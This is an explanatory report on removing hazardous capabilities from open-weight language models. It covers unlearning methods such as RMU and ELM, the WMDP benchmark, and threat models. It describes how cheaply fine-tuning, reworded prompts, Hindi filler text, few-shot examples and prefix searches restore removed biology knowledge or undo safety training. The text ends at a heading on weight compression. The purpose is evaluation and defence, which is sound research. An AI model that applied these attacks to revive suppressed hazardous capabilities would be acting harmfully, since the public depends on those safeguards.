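# Choosing threat models for capability removal in open-weight models

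## What does it mean to remove a capability from a model anyone can download?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Capability removal is any attempt to leave such a model without particular knowledge or skills. The usual example is knowledge useful for biological weapons, and a more recent one is hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking abilities of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking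 skills* (Constantin, 2026).

This question has become more pressing as open models have improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability.

### What publishing the weights changes

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen prompts and answers with separate filter programs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once a model is released, anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave out the filters, because they are external to the model. Nobody monitors what that person asks, and there is no account to close.

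The developer also cannot take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release.

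The most important change for capability removal is that users can alter the weights themselves. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity rather than its prompts, and it need not be malicious. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records, or a university can study how the model works, and such uses are among the main reasons for publishing weights. But Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. Modifying a model this way takes some skill, but using the result takes very little, so one competent team can strip a model's protections and upload the altered copy for everyone else. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction between strong and weak actors more important than either group alone.

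After release, the only protection left is whatever is built into the weights. Knowing how training changes weights helps show how much protection they can provide.

### How training changes the weights

At each training step, the training program runs some text through the model, computes the loss, which is large when the model's predictions are far from the target, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The batch size is the number of text samples in one step, so a hundred steps process 800 samples at a batch size of 8 and 6,400 at a batch size of 64. Some of those samples may be repeats. A claim that a model "withstood 1,000 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the number of distinct samples.

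Pretraining is the first and by far the longest phase of training. The model gains most of its knowledge in this phase, learning from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet. Fine-tuning is any later training, usually on much less text and for a narrower purpose, such as turning a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

Full fine-tuning may update every weight, which is expensive for a large model. A cheaper variant is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, give the formula for one layer of the model:

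$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ its output and $W_0$ the frozen matrix of original weights. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, the shared inner dimension of the two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in which parameters training can change, and either can use any amount of data, from ten examples to ten million.

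### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Developers have three main ways to keep a model from supplying dangerous information, and people often speak of them as if they were one.

Refusal training is the most common safeguard. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests being politely refused, so that it refuses similar requests. The model still has the knowledge, and a prompt designed to get past the refusal, called a jailbreak, can often retrieve it. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the training more directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gathers several demonstrations of how little these methods require. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, using LoRA and less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to undo safety training. Refusal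 training does not count as capability removal here because it does not try to take knowledge out, but it is the baseline that removal has to improve on.

Unlearning goes further by changing an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea comes from privacy law. If a person withdraws their records from a company's database, a model trained on those records should arguably lose them too. Lizzo and Heck explain that early researchers wanted the model after unlearning to be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the data without those records. Retraining a large language model for each request costs far too much, so practical methods only approximate that result.

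These methods usually use two collections of text. The forget set contains, or at least represents, what the model should lose. The retain set represents what it should keep, and helps protect its utility, meaning its ability on tasks that removal was not supposed to affect. One simple approach is to run training in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights to increase the loss. Lizzo and Heck describe this as notoriously unstable at scale, and it often damages unrelated abilities.

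Dangerous knowledge is also harder to remove than a person's records. Nobody can list every sentence relevant to bioweapons, so the forget set is only a sample, and the method has to generalise from it to the whole field. The field's boundary is also unclear, because much of virology is useful to both vaccine makers and attackers.

Data filtering keeps unwanted material out of the training text, so the model never learns it and doesn't have to be made to forget it. Bengio and colleagues call the curation and filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Unlearning can start from a finished model, but a developer has to choose a filter before a training run that may last months, and may discover only at the end that the filter let too much through. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied later, such as a textbook that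 a user pastes into the prompt.

### RMU, an unlearning method step by step

Much of the evidence about unlearning concerns a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that most later work uses.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text and passes them to the next layer. RMU makes these activations useless when the text is about a hazardous subject and leaves them unchanged otherwise.

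The procedure starts with two copies of the model, one frozen for reference and one that training will update. The developer picks a layer fairly early in the stack and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout. Training then minimises a loss with two parts. The forget part is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

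For each token $t$ in a forget-set text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens, this measures the squared distance between the updated model's activations at the chosen layer, $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$, and the point $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The constant $c$ sets how far out along the random direction that point lies. The loss reaches zero only if every token of every hazardous text produces the same activations, in which case the layers above receive nothing that distinguishes one such text from another. The retain part has the same form with a different target:

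$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

On harmless text it penalises any departure from the frozen copy's activations. The full loss adds the two, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets how much the second counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

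The direction seems to matter little, since a random one worked just as well. In an earlier version of the method, its designers steered activations toward what they took to be a "novice-like" direction, but after further experiments they attributed the effect to the size of the activations. Very large activations in an early layer are apparently hard for later layers to process.

Li and colleagues updated the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two below it, which saves memory. They had assembled a retain set of general biology papers but used ordinary Wikipedia text instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set. The biology forget set consisted of research papers that the question writers had drawn on for the test.

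### WMDP and the meaning of 25%

That test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 computer security and 408 chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, matters most here.

WMDP is a proxy because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself spread that knowledge. The question writers instead asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as its precursors or components, and removed any questions that experts flagged as sensitive. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the flagged biology questions private and tested a model on them before and after applying RMU. Both times, the model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy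 on the public ones. This is reasonable support for the proxy, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one method. The designers take a low score to suggest that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but they don't take a high score to show that it could guide someone through making a weapon, because that also requires reasoning and planning.

Each question has four options, and the scoring program counts as the model's answer whichever letter, A to D, it rates most probable. A model with no relevant information should score about 25%, the same as guessing. With 1,273 questions, luck would rarely move that score more than about 2.5 percentage points either way.

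RMU brought three models close to that level. The table gives the percentages of correct answers that Li and colleagues report, including on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that also has four options per question.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, before → after | MMLU overall, before → after | MMLU virology, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
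| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The older methods in the comparison did worse. SCRUB, the best of them on WMDP-Bio, lowered Zephyr-7B's score only to 43.8% and reduced its MMLU score by about 7 points. The RMU scores are close to chance but still above it, which may reflect leftover knowledge or cues in the wording of the options that help a guesser. The last column shows that Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B lost essentially all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology, a loss hidden in the overall MMLU score. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of precision and connect it with the use of Wikipedia text as the retain set.

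### What a score near chance leaves open

WMDP-Bio records only which letter a model chooses in answer to each question, and RMU's loss depends only on activations at one layer. Neither directly measures the knowledge stored in the weights. RMU updates three layers, and much of what the model learned in pretraining could survive in the many others, with the updated layers preventing it from reaching the output.

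Li and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether RMU removes knowledge or only hides it. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out the right answer from the internal activations of models after RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Yet they concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes so few layers. When they applied RMU to another model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the computer-security forget set, its score on the security questions recovered. They did not consider this a failure because their threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, was a closed service whose operator can always unlearn immediately before putting the model online. They said plainly that RMU does not prevent relearning, the return of removed knowledge through fine-tuning, in models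 with published weights.

A WMDP-Bio score of 25% could therefore come from a model that never saw the material, one whose unlearning erased it, or one that still contains it but can't use it because a few layers are disrupted. Someone who can only send questions to a hosted service may never notice the difference, but someone who has downloaded the weights of the third model can repair those layers with further training and make the knowledge usable again.

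## How much does the verdict depend on the attacker assumed?

RMU holds up against an attacker who only sends questions to a hosted model and fails against one who fine-tunes downloaded weights. Both results are correct, but readers can't interpret either one without knowing which attacker it assumes.

A threat model supplies that information, but most unlearning papers do not state one, as *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) observes. Its survey of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 found that 82% judged success by asking the model fixed lists of questions, some about the forget material and some about the retain material. According to *PrivUn* (2026), the common benchmarks, including WMDP, cover only passive attackers who observe the model's outputs. A paper that reports only WMDP accuracy has therefore assumed a very weak attacker, intentionally or not.

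### What a threat model has to state

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers should either limit their claims to a stated attacker and test within those limits, or test against the full range of changes that someone could make to the weights. They compare a limited claim to the TL-15 burglary rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

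A safe's rating specifies the tools, skill and time the attacker is assumed to have. A threat model for capability removal first has to specify the attacker's access, which may be to the prompt only, to the internal activations as well, or to the weights themselves. Prompt access and weight access are not fully separate, because some automatic searches for prompts use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Computing gradients requires the weights, but an attacker can run the search on a downloaded model and then try the resulting prompt on a hosted one.

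The attacker's data matters as much as their access. Someone who holds the removed documents can train on them directly, while someone who has only general biology papers or Wikipedia can only train on those and hope that the removed knowledge returns. Compute limits how long either can train. The threat model also needs an upper limit on compute, because someone who can train a capable model from scratch doesn't need the released one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes such attackers for this reason, along with those who could distil the model by training a new one on its outputs.

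The verdict depends partly on how many attempts the attacker is assumed to make. A fine-tuning attack that fails with one learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) may succeed with another. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with an attack and reported the most damaging result. A developer who tests only one setting is in effect assuming that the attacker will try only once. The attacker's skill also matters, because someone who understands how a safeguard works may be able to undo it where blind fine-tuning fails.

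The threat model also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% relative to its starting value. Without that condition, some attacked models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of their ability to help with them. The experiments concerned refusal, but the same condition makes sense for removal, because an attacker gains little from a model that answers virology questions correctly but can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

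These parts do not combine into a single ranking of attackers from weak to strong. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes tests of three open-weight models, including two with safeguards meant to survive tampering. Changing the prompt or the internal activations, without any training, still greatly increased harmful answers. This was again a study of refusal, but it shows why a defence that withstands a resource-intensive attack may still fail against one that needs few resources.

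### Three questions that tests often mix

A developer may want to know whether the removed knowledge comes back by accident, through ordinary use or benign fine-tuning. A researcher may want to know whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A government assessing the risk of a release may care mostly about the resources an attacker would need to make the model useful again. Each question needs its own test, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

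*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sorts the usual tests by the attacker each one assumes and by what it measures. The table below restates this scheme.

| Attacker | Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with no bad intent | Answers to direct questions | How often the model gives away removed knowledge by accident |
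| Someone who lacks the removed knowledge and tries jailbreaks or altered activations | Success rate of a sample of such attacks | Whether any attack in the sample works |
| The same person | Accuracy after a small relearning run | Whether the weights still hold knowledge that a small run can recover |
| The same person | Accuracy on some facts after a medium-sized training run on other, independent facts | Whether the weights still hold knowledge that a medium-sized run can recover |
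| Someone who retrains the model with limited compute | Steps or examples needed before accuracy returns | Whether an attacker can cheaply make the model useful again |

The row for ordinary users covers only direct questions, but for an open-weight model it should also cover benign fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records does not want to restore weapons-related knowledge by accident. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns such users, from worst-case security, which concerns anyone who tries to break the safeguard. A method that prevents only accidental tampering still has some value, but its success is not evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

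Whether knowledge remains in the weights is a stricter matter, and Deeb and Roger define it precisely. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has truly removed the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the true answer,

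$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from more general knowledge. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so experiments look for signs that it is above zero. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not require so much, because knowledge that is hard enough to reach might be harmless in practice.

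### Why slow relearning does not show that knowledge is gone

A relearning curve plots the model's accuracy on the removed subject against the number of fine-tuning steps. If accuracy climbs slowly, the attacker who ran those steps needed many of them to raise it, but the knowledge may still be in the model.

Deeb and Roger describe one difficulty, the lack of a reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 120 steps, the curve doesn't show whether training uncovered hidden knowledge or taught it afresh. Rosati and colleagues, for example, measured how many steps different versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, needed to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the lowest learning rate, a version treated with an unlearning method called ELM started at 20.4% and took 120 steps. The unaltered model, which had lost nothing, started at 48.2% in their set-up and still took 93. Most of those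 120 steps may therefore have little to do with unlearning.

The other difficulty is that a developer can make training slow without removing anything. Rosati and colleagues built a method, SpecDef, that does this on purpose. The learning rate has to be small where the loss curves sharply, or else training overshoots and the model breaks down. SpecDef makes the curvature enormous. It takes a weight matrix $W$, factors it in the standard way as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ (here $U$ and $V$ are rotations and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the stretching factors, called singular values), and multiplies the largest singular values by a huge number to give $\tilde{\Sigma}$. It then adds a second layer that cancels the change:

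$$W' = U\tilde{\Sigma}V^\top, \qquad C = U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^\top, \qquad CW' = U\Sigma V^\top = W$$

Together, the two new layers compute exactly what the old one did, so the model gives the same answers. In tests, its WMDP score moved by at most 0.1 points, even with a multiplier of one billion. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to retrain an ELM-treated model broke it at all five learning rates, usually after about ten steps, with accuracy still near 20%.

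Since $CW' = W$ holds for any model, a developer could apply SpecDef to one that still contains all the knowledge in the forget set. Its relearning curve would look very good, but its knowledge would be untouched. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the method can merge the paired layers back together. They prove more generally that an informed attacker can restore fast training against a broad class of such methods, with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends heavily on the attacker's skill, even when access, data and compute stay the same.

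A quick recovery is better evidence that knowledge survived, particularly if it takes only a few steps of fine-tuning on loosely related text. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that fine-tuning and even prompts can add new information to the model, so even a quick recovery may not mean the knowledge survived.

Even as a measure of the training needed to restore a capability, a relearning curve describes only one particular attack. In Rosati and colleagues' runs, an RMU-treated model had reached only 55.8% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but passed 60% in 23 steps at the highest. An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would have overstated the number of steps needed at least twentyfold. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model the same relearning budget, 50 documents from the forget corpus and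 at most 500 steps, and uses the results only to rank the models, not to measure their absolute robustness.

A final score can also hide differences in how much effort an attack takes. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) point out that a model that holds out for 400 steps resists better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end with the same accuracy. They therefore test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and multiply the error rate on WMDP-Bio by the average score on general tests, so that a model gets credit only while it lacks the hazardous knowledge and is still useful. The model's overall score is the area under the curve of these results.

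### One set of models, three attackers

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration of how much the attacker matters. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method used 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia as the retain set. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one public model, for a total of 65 models to attack.

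The methods vary widely. GradDiff increases the loss on the forget set and reduces it on the retain set. RMU scrambles activations, and RMU+LAT adds simulated attacks on those activations during training. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text toward random noise, while representation rerouting (RR) moves these representations in directions unrelated to their original ones. ELM trains the model to imitate a model that lacks knowledge of the subject. PB&J projects activations to damage performance on the forget set. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning so that the model learns to withstand them.

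Che and colleagues tried five prompt attacks on each model. Two used gradients to search for effective strings of tokens, and a third searched using the probabilities the model assigned to the text. The fourth used a second language model to propose and revise the wording, and the fifth was a prefix written by a person. Each attack had to add the same text to every question, so that a gain would reflect knowledge rather than a trick that forces a particular answer. Of the six tampering attacks, one perturbed the numerical encoding of the prompt, one perturbed activations at an early layer, and one deleted 15% of the weights. The other three were benign LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers from either the forget set or WMDP's non-hazardous biology retain set.

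The table gives the WMDP-Bio accuracy, in percent, of each method's best version. MT-Bench rates open-ended answers out of 10, so it detects models that can no longer write properly. The last column is a summary score that Che and colleagues devised.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
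| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 | 0.73 |

With no attack, ELM ranks first of eight, with the lowest accuracy. It falls to seventh after the best prompt attack and to last after the best tampering attack, where its accuracy is exactly that of the original model under tampering. RR at first moves up the ranking, since prompts raise its accuracy by only 2 points, but it regains 40 points under tampering. TAR goes from fifth place to first.

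TAR's first place means little, though, because the model can barely write fluent text (its MT-Bench score is 1.2). GradDiff has the same problem. Dahlgren and Muhamed later ranked a TAR model last of eleven in their own test, also because its general abilities had collapsed. If we exclude these two methods, ELM ranks first with no attack, RR ranks first against prompts, and RMU ranks first against tampering. A developer could truthfully advertise any of the three as the best available method by choosing which column to report.

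The columns also differ in how well they separate the methods. The most common test, which involves no attack, separates them least. Nearly all the methods score close to 25% on it, and the four lowest scores are within 2 points of one another, which is about what luck alone could produce on a test of this length. After tampering, the scores range from 36% to 71%.

The best prompt attack raised the original model's accuracy by 5 points although nobody had removed anything from it, so some of the gains in that column probably reflect better use of knowledge the model was already showing. ELM's 14-point gain is too large to explain that way, but RR's 2-point gain is smaller than the original model's.

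### How a summary score can hide the attacker

The unlearning score combines the loss of hazardous knowledge with the loss of everything else. Write $A$ for accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $Q$ for general utility, $M$ for the original model and $M'$ for the model after unlearning:

$$S(M') = \frac{[A(M)-A(M')]-[Q(M)-Q(M')]}{A(M)-0.25}$$

Utility is a weighted average, with half the weight on MT-Bench (rescaled from 0 to 1) and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. The denominator is the drop in accuracy that would bring the model down to chance. A score of 1 means chance-level accuracy on hazardous biology with no loss of utility, and the original model scores 0. For ELM, accuracy fell by 0.46 and utility by about 0.03, so the score is roughly $(0.46-0.03)/0.45$, or 0.95.

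This formula sensibly penalises methods that ruin the model, and it correctly puts TAR and GradDiff at the bottom. But $A(M')$ is the accuracy with no attack, so ELM gets nearly full marks even though tampering restored everything it had suppressed. Using the accuracy after the best tampering attack instead gives about 0.16 for RMU, 0.12 for PB&J, 0.07 for RR, and slightly below zero for ELM. These figures are rough, because the inputs are rounded and utility was measured before the attack. Even so, scores that were mostly between 0.7 and 1 fall close to zero. Che and colleagues also used the original score to choose which version of each method to put in the table, so other versions might have done somewhat better under tampering.

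### How little the strongest attacks cost

Tampering requires the weights, but in this experiment it needed less computation than most prompt attacks. One gradient-based prompt search used between 5,120 and 25,600 passes through the model, while the fine-tuning attacks are listed at 1 to 16 passes, each followed by an update to the weights. Batch sizes differ between methods, so the ratio is approximate, but fine-tuning clearly used less computation. It is often the easier option for someone who has downloaded the weights.

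Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps are enough to undo the best unlearning methods. They give the attack budget as at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The attack is small in either case, and it raised accuracy by more than 30 points for every method that had left the model usable.

A single fine-tuning step on 64 passages from the non-hazardous biology set raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text could hardly teach a model that much expert-level biology, so most of that knowledge was probably in the weights already. TAR was again the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning settings raising its accuracy by more than 10 points.

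### Can one attack stand in for another?

If different attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses, an evaluator would have to run all of them. To measure how much the attacks overlap, Che and colleagues tabulated the gain in accuracy that each of the 11 attacks produced on each of the 65 models. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be combined to approximate the whole table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The main one separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks.

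Results under the different prompt attacks were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so adding a fifth prompt attack to a test that already includes four yields little new information. Models that did badly under prompt attacks also tended to do badly under four of the tampering attacks: the two that perturb encodings or activations, pruning, and benign fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on biology papers worked more like an upper bound on prompt attacks. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that the researchers building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. An evaluator worried about prompts not yet invented can therefore get a cautious estimate from fine-tuning, even for a closed model. But a low score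 under prompt attacks did not predict resistance to fine-tuning, as RR shows.

The 89% figure deserves some caution because the 65 models came from eight methods applied to the same starting model, and the eight successive versions from one training run resemble each other. A new kind of unlearning could have a weakness that none of the three patterns captures.

### The limits of one model and one subject

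All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Larger models may store knowledge more redundantly or respond differently to unlearning, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. They ran a parallel experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and again found fine-tuning highly effective, but those models were also variants of the same Llama model.

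The attacks were tested on biology, using one multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio. The institute's staff also used a different, private evaluation of biology capabilities. After the researchers controlled for each model's WMDP-Bio score without tampering, the effect of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio predicted little about the private evaluation's results. Hacking skill, which involves carrying out procedures as well as recalling facts, might return more slowly or more quickly than biology knowledge.

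The small budgets also leave the ranking under tampering uncertain. RMU's 57% could be the most that fine-tuning can recover, or just the point where the attack stopped. Rosati and colleagues' later runs on Llama 3.1 8B suggest the second explanation, because they continued until accuracy passed 60%. At the highest learning rate in those runs, RMU took 23 steps and ELM took 20, so the 14-point gap in Che and colleagues' table may reflect a difference of only a few training steps.

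## What can be recovered without training the model?

Fine-tuning undid most unlearning methods within a few dozen steps, but many people who run an open-weight model never train it. They only type questions, often into a copy compressed to fit on a laptop. If removed knowledge comes back under those conditions, an attacker can recover it without any training.

### Rewording the question

Users of both hosted and downloaded models can reword a prompt, since this only requires sending text. Rewording might recover the targeted knowledge because the forget set is only a sample, often of research papers in English, and unlearning may not carry over to the same facts in another form. If the model suppresses its knowledge only when a prompt resembles those texts, a translation or an odd opening paragraph may get past the suppression.

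Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested the same eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared, on versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3. Their attacker sees the model's answers and output probabilities and knows that the developer tried to remove the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, but doesn't have the weights or training data. Jang and colleagues had another language model rewrite the WMDP-Bio questions as conversations or poems, remove technical terms or replace them with variables, and translate the questions into various languages. In other tests, they put filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before the original questions.

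Rewording a prompt can raise the score just by getting the model to answer in the right format, without bringing back any knowledge. Zephyr-7B treated with RMU gave a valid letter for only 37% of the plain questions. Jang and colleagues therefore also applied the usual WMDP scoring, which counts the most probable answer letter even if the model would write something else. The table gives these scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the best of ten rewordings for each method. All figures are percentages, and tinyMMLU is a selection of 100 questions from MMLU.

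| Method | Plain questions | Best rewording | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 (Hindi filler) | 58.1 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 35.2 (poem) | 61.2 |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.7 (Latin filler) | 58.5 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 (no technical terms) | 53.3 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0 | 31.7 (variables) | 50.1 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 (Hindi filler) | 49.6 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 28.8 (variables) | 45.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 26.8 (Latin filler) | 37.2 |

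Only ELM clearly leaked, and it did so in all three model families. The other gains are below 4 points, and choosing the best of ten attempts would produce a small gain by luck. On Zephyr-7B, which scored 66.5% before unlearning, Hindi filler raised accuracy after ELM from about 30% to 57.3%. English and Latin filler raised it to 40% at most, and translating the question itself into Hindi had no effect. Jang and colleagues do not know why Hindi filler works so well, but suggest that the way the model splits Hindi text into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

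Jang and colleagues conclude that models treated with RMU, PB&J and RR resisted the prompts while keeping their general abilities, and that the other four methods may have worked partly because they damaged the model's general abilities. This division is less certain for RMU and RMU+LAT, which are in different groups but differ by only 3 points on a 100-question test. They also describe RMU's result as robust knowledge removal, which is an overstatement because fine-tuning restored much of the lost accuracy in Che and colleagues' experiments.

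Papers that introduce new unlearning methods often test far fewer prompts. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both use one French translation of a benchmark about invented authors, plus two fixed jailbreak prompts. One of those prompts is an instruction to make up an answer if the model doesn't know one. Jailbreaks are designed to get past refusals, so their failure is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge.

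### Putting example questions in the prompt

An attacker who has a few related questions and their answers can put them in the prompt before the target question. This still requires only text access. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give and shift its internal activations, which may be enough to counteract shallow suppression.

Five examples did not help Jang and colleagues against RMU or ELM, but Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026, *RepSelect*) got a very different result with other methods. They applied six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answers on 95 held-out WMDP-Bio questions. The examples came from other questions in the same subject, so they did not supply the answers.

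Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to treat text from the forget set as a response to avoid, had reduced the probability of a correct answer to 0.139. Five examples brought it back to 0.511, compared with 0.517 for the original model given the same examples. For UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely, the probability rose from 0.132 to 0.510. It rose only from 0.205 to 0.294 for RMU and stayed near zero for RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues' own method.

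Five questions can't teach a model the answers to 95 others, so nearly all the tested knowledge must have survived in the NPO and UNDIAL models. But Sondej and colleagues strictly limited how much each method could disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text, and applying NPO more strongly might have made the knowledge harder to recover. The effect was also weaker on another model, Qwen3.5-9B, where the examples raised NPO's score from 0.062 to 0.111, compared with 0.163 for the original model.

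### Searching for a prefix

An attacker can use a program to search for a prefix that makes correct answers more probable. This search is easiest with access to the weights. It might expose knowledge that ordinary rewording misses, because the program can try strings that no person would think to write.

There is little evidence about how well optimised prefixes work on unlearned models. *POPS* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, reports 48% recovery with an established gradient search called GCG and 82% with a new method called prompt-optimized parameter shaking. As its name suggests, the new method doesn't rely on the prompt alone, so the 48% is the better guide to what a prefix can do. Even that figure could overstate what the model retained, because an optimised prefix might itself contain some of the answers.

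A more elaborate search does not always recover more of the removed capability. Che and colleagues' prompt attacks, which included gradient searches, reached at most 38% on their best ELM version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Jang and colleagues reached 54.7% on an ELM version of the same model with a few paragraphs of Hindi placeholder text. The two versions may differ, but a gap of almost 17 points suggests that the searches missed an easy attack.

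### Compressing the weights

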